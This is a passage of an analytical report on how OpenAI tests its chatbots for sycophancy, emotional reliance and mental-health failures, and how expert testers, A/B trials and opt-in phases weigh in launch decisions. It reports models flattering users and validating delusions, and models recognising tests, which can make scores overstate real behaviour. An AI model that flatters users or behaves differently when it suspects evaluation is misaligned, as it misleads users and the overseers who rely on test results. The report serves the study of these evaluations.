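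The remedy is to keep part of the test separate from training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that half the prompts in its fixed tests of jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety training) came from an attacking model that had played no part in generating the training data. After training had finished, OpenAI also built several of its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions. A developer could apply both methods to sycophancy without much trouble, by writing new scenarios once the candidate model exists and grading the responses with a model that had no role in the reward.

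### The tests that followed GPT-5

In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI promised further work on emotional dependency and mental distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, followed with two new tests. The emotional reliance test checks whether the model's answers comply with OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The mental health test does the same for conversations in which the user shows signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. Both scores are the share of answers that comply with the policy.

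OpenAI compared its default model of 15 August with an update it launched on 3 October. The score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.976, and for mental health from 0.273 to 0.926.

OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which makes those starting scores look alarming and exaggerates the improvement. In the extreme case, suppose two equally good models each fail one prompt in ten, independently of each other, and the test keeps only the prompts that the older model failed. The older model scores 0 and the newer one 0.9. OpenAI's selection can't have been that strict, since the August model passed half of one test and a quarter of the other. The company also estimates that the update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%. The improvement is therefore probably real, but the tests can't show how large it is in ordinary use.

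With GPT-5.1 in November, OpenAI added both tests to the standard set it runs before each release, according to its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The addendum says the tests typically use very long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly, to see whether the new model recovers or continues the same behavior.

The new tests immediately showed a change, with GPT-5.1 Instant scoring slightly worse than the October model on both. A small A/B sample also suggested it did worse on emotional reliance, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model and said it was investigating. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse on emotional reliance in the offline test, which used prepared conversations, but better in live traffic, where the result had high confidence. Both results can be correct because the prepared conversations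 are close to a worst case, while live traffic is mostly ordinary.

By December, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.915 on mental health, up from 0.684, and 0.955 on emotional reliance, up from 0.785. OpenAI described the whole GPT-5.2 family as improved on these tests, although GPT-5.2 Instant's emotional reliance score fell slightly, from 0.945 to 0.938.

### Simulated conversations

Prepared conversations are limited as a test for sycophancy and related behaviours because the user's messages are fixed. If a model slowly encourages a delusion, the user's later messages won't show the delusion growing in response. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) introduced a test in which a program plays a realistic user who tries to draw out bad behaviour, and each new message depends on what the model has just written. The grader then checks every reply instead of only the last one. OpenAI runs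 these conversations for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

In August OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a supplement about new ChatGPT models, listed scores for several versions side by side. Four of them show the general picture:

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.996 | 0.965 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.991 | 0.989 |
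| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 0.981 | 0.961 |

These scores all look excellent, but they are calculated per message, not per conversation. If a conversation has 20 replies and violations occur independently, a score of 0.987 means that 77% of conversations contain no violation, while 0.965 means that only 49% do. Real violations probably cluster in a few bad conversations, which would make both percentages higher. Even so, a gap of two points per message can be a large gap per conversation, and the whole conversation is what matters for someone in the middle of a delusion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the fall in the emotional reliance score as not statistically significant and adds that bad responses had not become more common in live trials. It would be useful to also report the share of conversations with at least one violation.

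Scores from different system cards are hard to compare. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a mental health score of 0.981. The July card for GPT-5.6 lists the same model at 0.820, although the scores of the three older models in the table are identical to those in April. OpenAI says in general terms that it compares against recent versions of its models and that its graders and datasets change, but it doesn't explain this drop. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.991, which is a large improvement over 0.820 but only a slight one over 0.981.

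In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three kinds of simulated conversation. Models increasingly recognise tests, however, which may affect results like these. When OpenAI replayed its own staff's coding tasks, it found signs in Astra's written reasoning that the model took the task for a test in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Coding tasks differ from chats with a distressed user, but if models also recognise simulated chats as tests, the scores will overstate how well they behave with real people.

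### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has another method, which it calls *deployment simulation*, that largely avoids invented users. It takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the model's last answer and has the candidate model write a new one, which a grading model then labels. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* presents this as a way to avoid unrepresentative prompts and to find, before launch, new kinds of misbehaviour that tests written for known faults might miss.

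The results suggest that the failures seen in the high-pressure tests are rare in ordinary use. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI estimated that about 10 in every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking would break the emotional reliance policy, compared with 16 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Such estimates seem fairly accurate. When OpenAI simulated the deployment of GPT-5.5, the simulated and actual rates of disallowed content differed by a median factor of 1.2.

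In a replayed conversation, the candidate model writes only the final answer, and the older model wrote all the earlier ones. The replay therefore won't show whether the candidate's flattery builds up over twenty exchanges and changes what the user types next. Simulated conversations can show this, but their user is artificial, so a developer would want both kinds of test.

Outsiders could try something similar using public conversations. OpenAI had five of its models write new answers to roughly 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, and graded the answers for 19 categories of misbehaviour. It warns that older public conversations may not provoke the same failures as current traffic. They seem better suited to testing for flattery than for most other faults, because people were already showing chatbots their poems and business plans when those conversations took place.

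### What happened to the sycophancy score

The only sycophancy scores OpenAI has published are from August 2025. The October addendum has none, and there is no section on sycophancy in the August supplement or in the cards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6. The GPT-6 Astra card reports many tests of safety, health, hallucination and alignment, but none of sycophancy. OpenAI may well still run a sycophancy test internally and still use it as a reward.

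The emotional reliance score can't replace a sycophancy score because it concerns the relationship between the user and the chatbot, while sycophancy concerns whether the chatbot tells the truth when the user would rather hear something else. A model can overpraise the bakery plan and agree that 10% growth doubles sales in five years without encouraging any attachment to itself. It can also foster dependence without agreeing with anything, such as by suggesting that the user's friends don't really understand them. The GPT-5 score also reflected a level of sycophancy, which can be mild, whereas the emotional reliance test checks only whether an answer broke a policy. Perhaps one answer in 10,000 violates that policy. If flattery had been that rare in April 2025, it's unlikely that so many users would have noticed it within a day.

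The mental health test comes closer, because validating a delusion is among the worst things a sycophantic model can do. Platformer, a technology newsletter, noted in its coverage of OpenAI's mental health figures that chatbots trained to be agreeable can push users into "spirals of delusion". But in the bakery example, the test would at best cover something like the heart tablets, and only if the user also showed signs of delusion or mania.

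The July 2026 card does include two tests in which a user's opinion could sway the model. In one, a patient proposes a diagnosis, and in the other, a user suggests the answer to a moral question. But OpenAI uses them to test whether a second model can tell from the first model's written reasoning that the user's opinion influenced the answer. This had become harder on the moral questions because GPT-5.6 Sol less often wrote that the suggestion had swayed it. The score doesn't measure how often the model was swayed, which is what a reader interested in sycophancy would want to know.

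Continued sycophancy scores would have been most useful when OpenAI changed how its models talk. OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than its predecessor, a change that could bring flattery back. The emotional reliance score dipped with that model, but without a sycophancy score, readers can't tell whether sycophancy rose too.

The omission fits a wider pattern, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes in his commentary *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's system cards lack a lot of what Anthropic includes in its own. xAI has a worse record on sycophancy than OpenAI in other respects, but it has published sycophancy rates for successive models, which allowed outsiders to see that the rate rose in Grok 4.1.

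## Giving weight to expert testers when the metrics look good

A sycophancy test won't detect other faults, and the next bad update may have one that nobody has written a test for. Sycophancy was such a fault in April 2025. Only the expert testers noticed that something was wrong with HH. OpenAI overruled them, then later promised to take such warnings more seriously.

### What the testers reported

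The Model Behavior team did the "vibe check" on HH. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team had over the years changed the chatbot's voice from that of a cautious robot to that of a warm friend. Testers judged broadly whether the model's replies felt helpful, respectful and in line with the Model Spec.

It is less clear what the testers were supposed to look for, because OpenAI's account is ambiguous. It says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing", as some testers were more concerned about tone and style. This could mean that testers never reported sycophancy, or that nobody told them to watch for it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, takes it to mean that OpenAI told testers to focus on tone and style and gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. OpenAI mentions no instruction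 to focus on tone and style, and the sentence reads more naturally as a description of what worried the testers.

If nobody had asked testers about flattery, a better briefing might have been enough to fix the problem. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the Model Behavior team complained specifically that the model was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. If that complaint reached the people who decided on the launch, the testers lacked influence, and better instructions would have changed little.

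Both accounts may also describe the same complaint. Gushing praise is part of a model's tone, so a tester who objected to the tone may have been reporting sycophancy without using that word.

### Why the A/B result won

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, a newsletter post on how companies train chatbots, Lambert (2025) estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release. Nearly all of them looked good for HH, but some testers felt that the model was slightly off. Lambert adds that this feeling is common with models, and that it is hard to pin down what is wrong or even to be sure that you aren't imagining it. Researchers build their careers on improving measurable scores, and when they have so many, they can easily assume that the scores cover everything important. But adding more tests doesn't help detect flattery if none of them measures it.

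The A/B test also measured how often users came back, which OpenAI's product managers cared about. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the New York Times that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, which was controversial inside the company at the time. By April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important metric, and HH did well on daily returns. An objection from the testers therefore had to outweigh a gain that the product team wanted.

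Willison said the biggest miss of the episode was letting the automated tests and A/B results override the vibe checks. Lambert quotes a rule from Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right because the company is measuring the wrong thing. The rule fits April 2025 well but is suspect in general, because people tend to remember the cases where the anecdotes were right.

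OpenAI promised to block launches on qualitative signals even when A/B results were good, but it did not say who would decide or how strong the signal had to be. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, reads the promise as a form of veto for the testers but complains of seeing no specific commitment not to make the same wrong call again. The complaint is fair, because OpenAI promised to weigh quantitative and qualitative signals together, and by its own account it had already done so in April.

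### How much an objection should count

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one candidate model in ten has a serious behaviour fault. Testers object to 60% of the faulty candidates and 15% of the sound ones, so they miss many faults and raise many false alarms. The A/B test is positive for 80% of both groups, because users in the trial don't notice the fault or don't mind it.

Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 are faulty, and testers object to 60 of them. They also object to 135 of the 900 sound candidates. After an objection, the chance of a fault is

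$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.60}{0.10 \times 0.60 + 0.90 \times 0.15} = \frac{0.060}{0.195} \approx 0.31.$$

Testers who object are wrong more than two times in three, and yet their objection triples the chance of a fault, from 10% to 31%. A positive A/B result does nothing to lower it. Of the candidates that drew an objection, 48 faulty ones and 108 sound ones also do well in the A/B test, and 48 out of 156 is still 31%. (This assumes that, among faulty candidates and among sound ones, the A/B result is unrelated to whether testers objected.)

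Whether to block depends on the costs. Let $B$ be the extra cost of launching a faulty model instead of holding it back, and $D$ the cost of needlessly delaying a sound one. Blocking is the better choice when

$$0.31\,B > 0.69\,D, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad B > 2.25\,D.$$

In April, the harm from the bad launch ($B$) included several days of bad advice to some of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, an emergency rollback and public embarrassment. Holding HH back for two weeks to find out what was bothering the testers would have delayed some improvements. It's hard to believe that the launch did less than 2.25 times as much harm as that delay would have.

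The answer depends on how common faults are. If only one candidate in fifty is faulty, an objection raises the chance of a fault to just 7.5%, and blocking makes sense only if a bad launch does more than about 12 times as much harm as a needless delay. OpenAI's record at the time suggested a much higher rate. Altman had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and the company had released five major ones in about a year. Five updates are far too small a sample to rely on, but if 40% of updates really were faulty, an objection would raise the chance of a fault to 73%.

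For sycophancy, the example probably overstates how reassuring a good A/B test result is. People like flattery, so faulty candidates may do better than sound ones. If the test is positive for 90% of faulty candidates and 70% of sound ones, a good result after a tester's objection raises the chance of a fault from 31% to 36%. A trial that also measures sycophancy, as OpenAI's did for GPT-5, can be much more informative. If it gives a good result for 20% of faulty candidates and 80% of sound ones, a good result lowers the chance back to 10%.

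### Ways to give testers weight

The simplest way to give expert testers weight is a veto. Mowshowitz would give one to the testers as a group, so that if they agree a model feels off, whoever wants to launch it has to persuade them. Mowshowitz argues that the company must at least find out why the model feels off before launching it. In the example, a veto stops 60 of the 100 faulty candidates but also delays 135 sound ones. Even so, at OpenAI's pace of five major updates a year, testers with these error rates would object only about once a year.

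The greater danger is that testers would keep quiet unless they felt sure, if one objection could hold up months of their colleagues' work. Suppose they now object to only 30% of faulty candidates and 3% of sound ones. Slightly more than half of their objections are then correct, which makes them look like better judges, but 70 of the 100 faulty candidates get through without an objection, up from 40.

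A company could instead require whoever approves the launch to answer each objection in writing. This takes a few hours and barely delays the launch. It would also have settled the dispute about April, because the launch file would show whether anyone had complained about over-the-top validation and, if so, what the reply was. The approver could still give an empty reply, such as "Users in the A/B test preferred this model", which in the example has no bearing on whether the testers are right. The requirement is much more useful if the reply has to cite evidence that would have come out differently had the fault been present.

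An objection could also trigger a new test aimed at whatever the testers noticed. Suppose this test catches 80% of faulty candidates and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Of the 195 candidates that drew an objection, it would stop 48 faulty ones and about 14 sound ones. That is a much better trade-off than the veto, which stops 12 more faulty candidates but also delays more than 120 additional sound ones, and for longer than a test would take. If the new test clears a candidate, the chance of a fault falls to 9%, slightly below what it was before anyone objected.

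Turning an objection into a test only works when testers can describe what bothers them well enough. HH's testers apparently could, and a few hundred prompts that invited flattery would probably have shown the problem. If testers can report only an odd feeling, engineers may test for the wrong thing and assume a good score resolves the objection. OpenAI's existing behaviour tests had already provided false reassurance of this kind.

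Finally, a company can name one person who must approve the model's behaviour before each launch. This option is the closest to OpenAI's promise to "explicitly approve model behavior for each launch", though OpenAI didn't name an approver. Naming one makes objections less likely to get lost between teams and makes that person accountable for the decision. It takes little besides the approver's time, but it fails if the approver reports to the executive who wants the launch or defers to the same metrics everyone else sees.

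OpenAI gives its experts an advisory role even on the most dangerous capabilities. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If the people who judge a model's tone had a binding veto, they would have more formal power than the group that judges whether it could help with a biological weapon. It seems more realistic to let their objections trigger a test, and to have a named person decide in writing when nobody can say what to test for. This would have had a good chance of stopping HH.

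### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI first responded by turning the testers' judgement into a measurement. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's main lesson was that it urgently needed sycophancy tests. Work on them was already under way, and its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. In a Reddit discussion reported in Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's head of model behaviour said the company was thinking about how to evaluate sycophancy in a more "objective" and scalable way. Developing these tests was sensible and helped with GPT-5, but it doesn't help testers who notice a fault that nobody has measured yet, as they did in April.

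The best-documented use of expert judgement since then is in mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, drawn from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Between them, they wrote ideal replies to difficult prompts, analysed the model's replies, rated the safety of replies from different models, and gave general advice. OpenAI also asked outside specialists to review its definitions of good and bad behaviour, which it uses to train models and to track them before and after launch. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies and found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the October model than from GPT-4o.

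Such work can change the selection criterion, because it helps define what training rewards. Within mental health, the clinicians probably had more influence on the model than a veto would have given them. They also helped write tests that OpenAI runs on new models before release, so their judgement still counts even if nobody consults them again. But they were judging replies in situations that OpenAI had already identified as risky. In April, the Model Behavior team's job was instead to talk to a new model about anything and notice what nobody had anticipated.

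OpenAI also set up an advisory council of outside researchers in October 2025. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's role as advising, asking questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. Members had already influenced which parental controls the company built first and how it worded the alerts it sends to parents of teenagers in distress. The company added that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) reports criticism from the news site Ars Technica that none of the eight members specialised in suicide prevention.

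The council soon objected to OpenAI's plan to launch "adult mode", which would have let ChatGPT write erotica. It unanimously warned that the feature could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find ways to use it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI kept working on the feature. In March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors had all pushed back, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The advisers got the result they wanted, but outsiders can't tell how much their warning influenced the decision compared with the investors' doubts.

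Some of OpenAI's work on personality now belongs to a team that trains models. *Agent Post-Training, Personality*, an undated job advertisement, describes a role that involves turning "qualitative judgments about model behavior" into tests, graders and changes to training, and improving the reward models. A person in this job could remove a fault months before any launch meeting. The same person would also study which behaviours lead to satisfaction and continued use, the kind of signal that favoured HH when qualitative judgement failed to stop it. People who helped to train a model may also find it harder to see its faults.

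OpenAI made a similar change to its safety teams in 2026, when it placed them under a new vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* cites critics who responded that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less power to delay a product. OpenAI can still stop a launch under the new structure. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that the company scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns in internal testing.

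Commercial pressure on these decisions continued. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the New York Times. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year, so a tester who objected to an engaging model would also be objecting to a company goal.

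### Whether testers deserve the weight

One objection is that expert testers aren't accountable to users, who didn't choose them, can't read their reports and may not share their preferences. Lambert suspects that many people at leading AI companies use clever prompts or special versions of the models, so their experience differs from an ordinary user's. The public evidence of the testers' accuracy is mainly one correct warning. GG, the March version that OpenAI went back to, was also too agreeable, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone on the team objected to it.

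However, developers can measure how good their testers are. They could give testers unlabelled models, some sound and some with known faults, such as HH, and count how often the testers object to each kind. That would replace the invented 60% and 15% with real figures without requiring years of launches.

The clinicians' work gives some idea of what to expect. When OpenAI had several of them judge whether a reply was desirable, they agreed 71 to 77% of the time. Suppose that every reply has a right answer and that each clinician independently finds it with probability $q$. Two of them then agree with probability

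$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

Agreement of 74% implies that $q$, the chance that a single judge is right, is about 0.85. A majority of three such judges would be right about 94% of the time if their errors were independent. Real experts share training and blind spots, so the gain from a panel is smaller. Disagreement at this level is still a reason to ask several experts and record their answers separately, rather than ignore them all.

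Relying on user approval also involves taste, because somebody at OpenAI decided that thumbs-up ratings and daily returns should count and that a feeling of unease should not. Testers can at least give reasons, which others can compare with the published Model Spec. In discussing a different kind of fault, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) makes the broader complaint that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Better-organised testers would improve the company's decision but wouldn't resolve that complaint, because the company would still decide.

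A second complaint is that this is excessive for a fault that OpenAI fixed within days. In the example, a quick rollback makes $B$ small, and if $B$ is less than 2.25 times the harm from a delay, launching despite the objection is the right choice. $B$ is probably that small when the fault is a clumsy joke or an irritating verbal habit.

The rollback only partly fixed the sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew HH after four days but kept GG, which was milder, and didn't release GPT-5, a less validating default model, until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. They don't attribute these cases to HH, and nobody can say how many a less agreeable model would have prevented. But HH's four days of use don't explain why some users were caught up in such conversations for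 weeks or months.

HH was also withdrawn quickly because its flattery was so blatant that people posted screenshots of it. A company can't count on users to expose a subtler version that most of them enjoy. Asking testers what bothers them and running a few hundred extra prompts would take a few days, perhaps once or twice a year.

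## Testing with users: opt-in phases, A/B tests and the demand for GPT-4o

Staff testers can notice an odd tone, but a small team can't try a model on everything hundreds of millions of people will use it for. In its first statement on the April incident, OpenAI therefore promised more ways for users to try a model and comment on it before launch. Three days later it proposed an opt-in "alpha" phase for this and said it would also improve its A/B tests.

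### What volunteers can add

The people in an A/B test haven't volunteered and may never learn that they took part. Because the company picks them at random, they are typical users, and any difference between their reactions and everyone else's comes from the new model or from chance. But they give no reasons, so a thumbs-up for a correct answer looks the same as a thumbs-up for a flattering one.

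Volunteers in an opt-in test know that they are trying something new and can describe what they notice. A comment such as "It calls everything I write brilliant" would have shown OpenAI in April that it lacked a test for sycophancy. A fault can surface this way even if few people notice it. If one volunteer in fifty would notice and report the fault, the chance of at least one report from 200 volunteers is $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or about 98%. The company still has to read the report and act on it, and in April OpenAI overrode a similar warning from its own staff.

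People who volunteer for an opt-in test aren't typical users. Suppose 60% of all users like a candidate model, but only 30% of enthusiasts do. If enthusiasts make up 5% of users but 80% of volunteers, only about 36% of volunteers will like the model. An A/B test across all users would then show that most people like it, and the opt-in test would show that most don't, even though both results are accurate for the people tested.

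Something like this may have happened with HH. Users in its A/B test liked it, but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it as soon as it came out, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An alpha phase would probably have recruited from the vocal group, so it would have had a good chance of catching the flattery. In August, however, vocal users demanded the return of GPT-4o, the more flattering model. They may have been different people, but a company that simply followed its volunteers' preferences could go wrong as easily as one that relied on thumbs-up ratings. Opt-in testing is more useful for finding complaints to investigate than for measuring what users prefer.

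People who know they are testing a model also behave differently. They try trick questions and are less likely to ask about a real personal problem, such as a quarrel with their sister. OpenAI said in May that it hadn't fully recognised how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and an alpha phase is a poor way to test how a model handles such requests.

### What a short trial misses

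Some faults, such as growing reliance on the model, take longer to appear than either kind of test usually lasts. Suppose a new version leads one user in ten to spend 2% more time with it each week than the week before, while everyone else's use stays the same. After two weeks, those users are spending 4% more time with it, but the average across all users has risen by only 0.4%, which could easily go unnoticed in a small trial. After six months, the same one in ten are spending two-thirds more time with it than at the start.

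A longer A/B test would detect the rise, but if it counted frequent use as success, it would record growing reliance as an improvement. Volunteers' feedback might be no better, since someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may report that it's wonderful.

OpenAI had seen a hint of this in 2024 among people who knew they were testing. Outside testers given early access to a more humanlike voice mode thanked the chatbot more often and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. OpenAI's safety researchers then worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to analyse survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and run a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use the chatbot daily.

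Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that voice mode made no difference. The people with the worst mental and social outcomes, on average, were those who used ChatGPT the most. The testers had therefore raised a real issue, attachment, but misidentified its cause. The finding doesn't show that heavy use harmed anyone, because lonely or troubled people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, the finding is awkward for a company that picks models by how often people come back, since its most frequent users include the people who are doing worst.

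A developer could get better evidence by leaving a random group on the old model for several months after a launch and asking both groups how they are sleeping and whether they still see their friends. This would delay the improvements for one group, and the results would come too late for that launch decision, though they could inform the next one.

### Whether OpenAI ran the alpha phase

There seems to be no public record that OpenAI ran its proposed alpha phase for any model, and so no evidence of whether it had an effect. OpenAI may still have run one, since it promised the phase only in "some cases" and a small trial under a confidentiality agreement would leave few traces. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, describes offline tests and online experiments but no trial with volunteers.

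Software companies use the word "alpha" for almost any early version, so the word alone isn't evidence of an opt-in test. In September 2025, a list of "Alpha models", including one called "Agent with truncation", briefly appeared in the ChatGPT app for people who hadn't signed up to test anything. TestingCatalog, a site that follows unreleased AI features, thought the list had appeared by accident, probably because of a setting on OpenAI's servers.

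Early access for business partners is also different from an opt-in phase. A company that builds a product on a model finds out whether the new version breaks that product, which is useful, but it has little reason to notice that the model praises users' writing too much. A staged rollout, in which subscribers on more expensive plans get a model first, is not an opt-in phase either, because the company has already decided to launch. Those subscribers have paid for early access but haven't agreed to report on it, and OpenAI learns from them mainly what it would learn from any other users. Staging does limit how many people encounter a fault before the company can withdraw the model.

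### What the A/B tests measure now

OpenAI changed its A/B tests more visibly. It had concluded that its April tests lacked the right signals to show how sycophantic the GPT-4o update HH was. When it tested GPT-5 that summer, it measured both how users reacted and how sycophantic a sample of live answers was.

Later trials included other safety measures. GPT-5.3 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.2 Instant on OpenAI's offline self-harm tests (0.895 against 0.923 on prepared conversations, and 0.911 against 0.920 on simulated ones). OpenAI then reviewed answers from its online experiments, saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm, released the model and promised to look into the discrepancy. Two months later, for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI also reviewed live answers on mental health and emotional reliance, and again saw no increase. OpenAI doesn't mention sycophancy in either account.

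How reassuring this is depends on how many answers OpenAI graded, which it didn't report. Bad responses of this kind are rare. Take the rate OpenAI estimated for GPT-5.4 Thinking, about 10 answers in 100,000 that break the policy on emotional reliance, and suppose that a new model doubles it. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.0001 + 0.0002)}{(0.0002 - 0.0001)^2} \approx 235{,}000$$

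answers from each model. An automatic grader could read that many. With 20,000 answers from each, OpenAI would expect two bad responses from the old model and four from the new one, and could truthfully say that it had observed no clear increase.

For both Instant models, the live review supported a launch after an offline score had fallen. That may well have been correct, since the offline prompts are deliberately difficult. But in the known examples, the new measurements have only supported launches and have never stopped a model that users liked. They serve as a check within a trial that also still measures user approval.

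After GPT-5 launched, user approval also helped decide which model answered each message. ChatGPT used a program called a router to choose between the fast model and the slower reasoning model. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included how often users preferred a response, when they switched models by hand, and measured correctness. A model that flattered people more would do better on some of those signals. The risk was probably small with GPT-5, because both of its main models had low sycophancy scores and correctness counted as well, but the same kind of signal had helped to produce HH a few months earlier.

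### Announcing small updates

OpenAI didn't proactively announce the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. As a result, it promised to announce even small updates and their known limitations.

OpenAI has disclosed the known limitations of named models much better than it did in the April note, which did not mention that GPT-4o had become more agreeable. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.3 Instant card that the model did worse than its predecessors on disallowed sexual content. It had also lost about 10 percentage points on criteria for handling medical emergencies, especially on when to ask for more details before sending someone to get help. However, few users open this technical document, and it has no figure for sycophancy, the limitation that led to the promise.

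OpenAI's record on small updates is harder to judge. The company published test scores for the 3 October 2025 update that same month, and later for a June 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant. But its promise covered every update, and outsiders could show that OpenAI had broken it only by catching a change the company hadn't announced. In April 2025 they could do that within hours because the change was so obvious. A slight increase in agreeableness would be much harder to prove, particularly without published sycophancy scores to compare.

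### The return of GPT-4o

The hardest test of the reforms came on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, a more sycophantic model, from ChatGPT. Many users objected, and some found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers and kept GPT-5 as the default. By early 2026, subscribers had to select GPT-4o from a sub-menu for each new chat, according to the Wall Street Journal article in To Vima. OpenAI said it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to the new model, particularly for generating creative ideas, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

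The dispute went on through the autumn. In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company began letting customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". Later that month, questions about GPT-4o dominated a live Q&A with Altman. He said that some users loved the model but that it was harming other users in ways they didn't want, and he promised that paying adults would keep access to it for the time being.

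On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) justified the decision by saying that users' feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had better personalities and let people adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the retirement took place on that date. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, one of the models meant to provide what people missed about GPT-4o, from ChatGPT on 11 March, four months after its release.

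People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI had also found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and preferred to move users to safer models. The public announcement leaves out this reason. Both accounts can be true, because a company can more easily withdraw a model it already considers risky when few people use it.

The 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o because it is a share of all ChatGPT users, most of whom couldn't choose the model. If one user in twenty paid for a subscription, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access, and they had to select GPT-4o again for every chat. That could be hundreds of thousands of people a day. But the protests overstated demand, since people who were content with GPT-5 had no reason to sign a petition. There were more than half a dozen petitions, signed by more than 20,000 people in all. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026),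 in Fortune, attributes the protests partly to the newer model's colder personality.

Attachment to the model explains part of the demand. A Syracuse University researcher who analysed posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o found a clear emotional attachment in about 27% of them, according to The Decoder. One user told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide. But a California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over users who killed themselves, attempted suicide, had breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. A support group called the Human Line Project had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. Those counts can't show how much more dangerous GPT-4o was than other models. It had been the default on the most popular chatbot for over a year, so it would appear in most cases even if every model were equally risky.

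### Do people prefer sycophantic answers?

We can't tell from the campaign for GPT-4o whether people like sycophancy itself, because GPT-4o differed from GPT-5 in many other ways. An experiment can vary one thing at a time. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026).

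In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a personal dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version of GPT-4o instructed to side with the user or to one instructed to disapprove.

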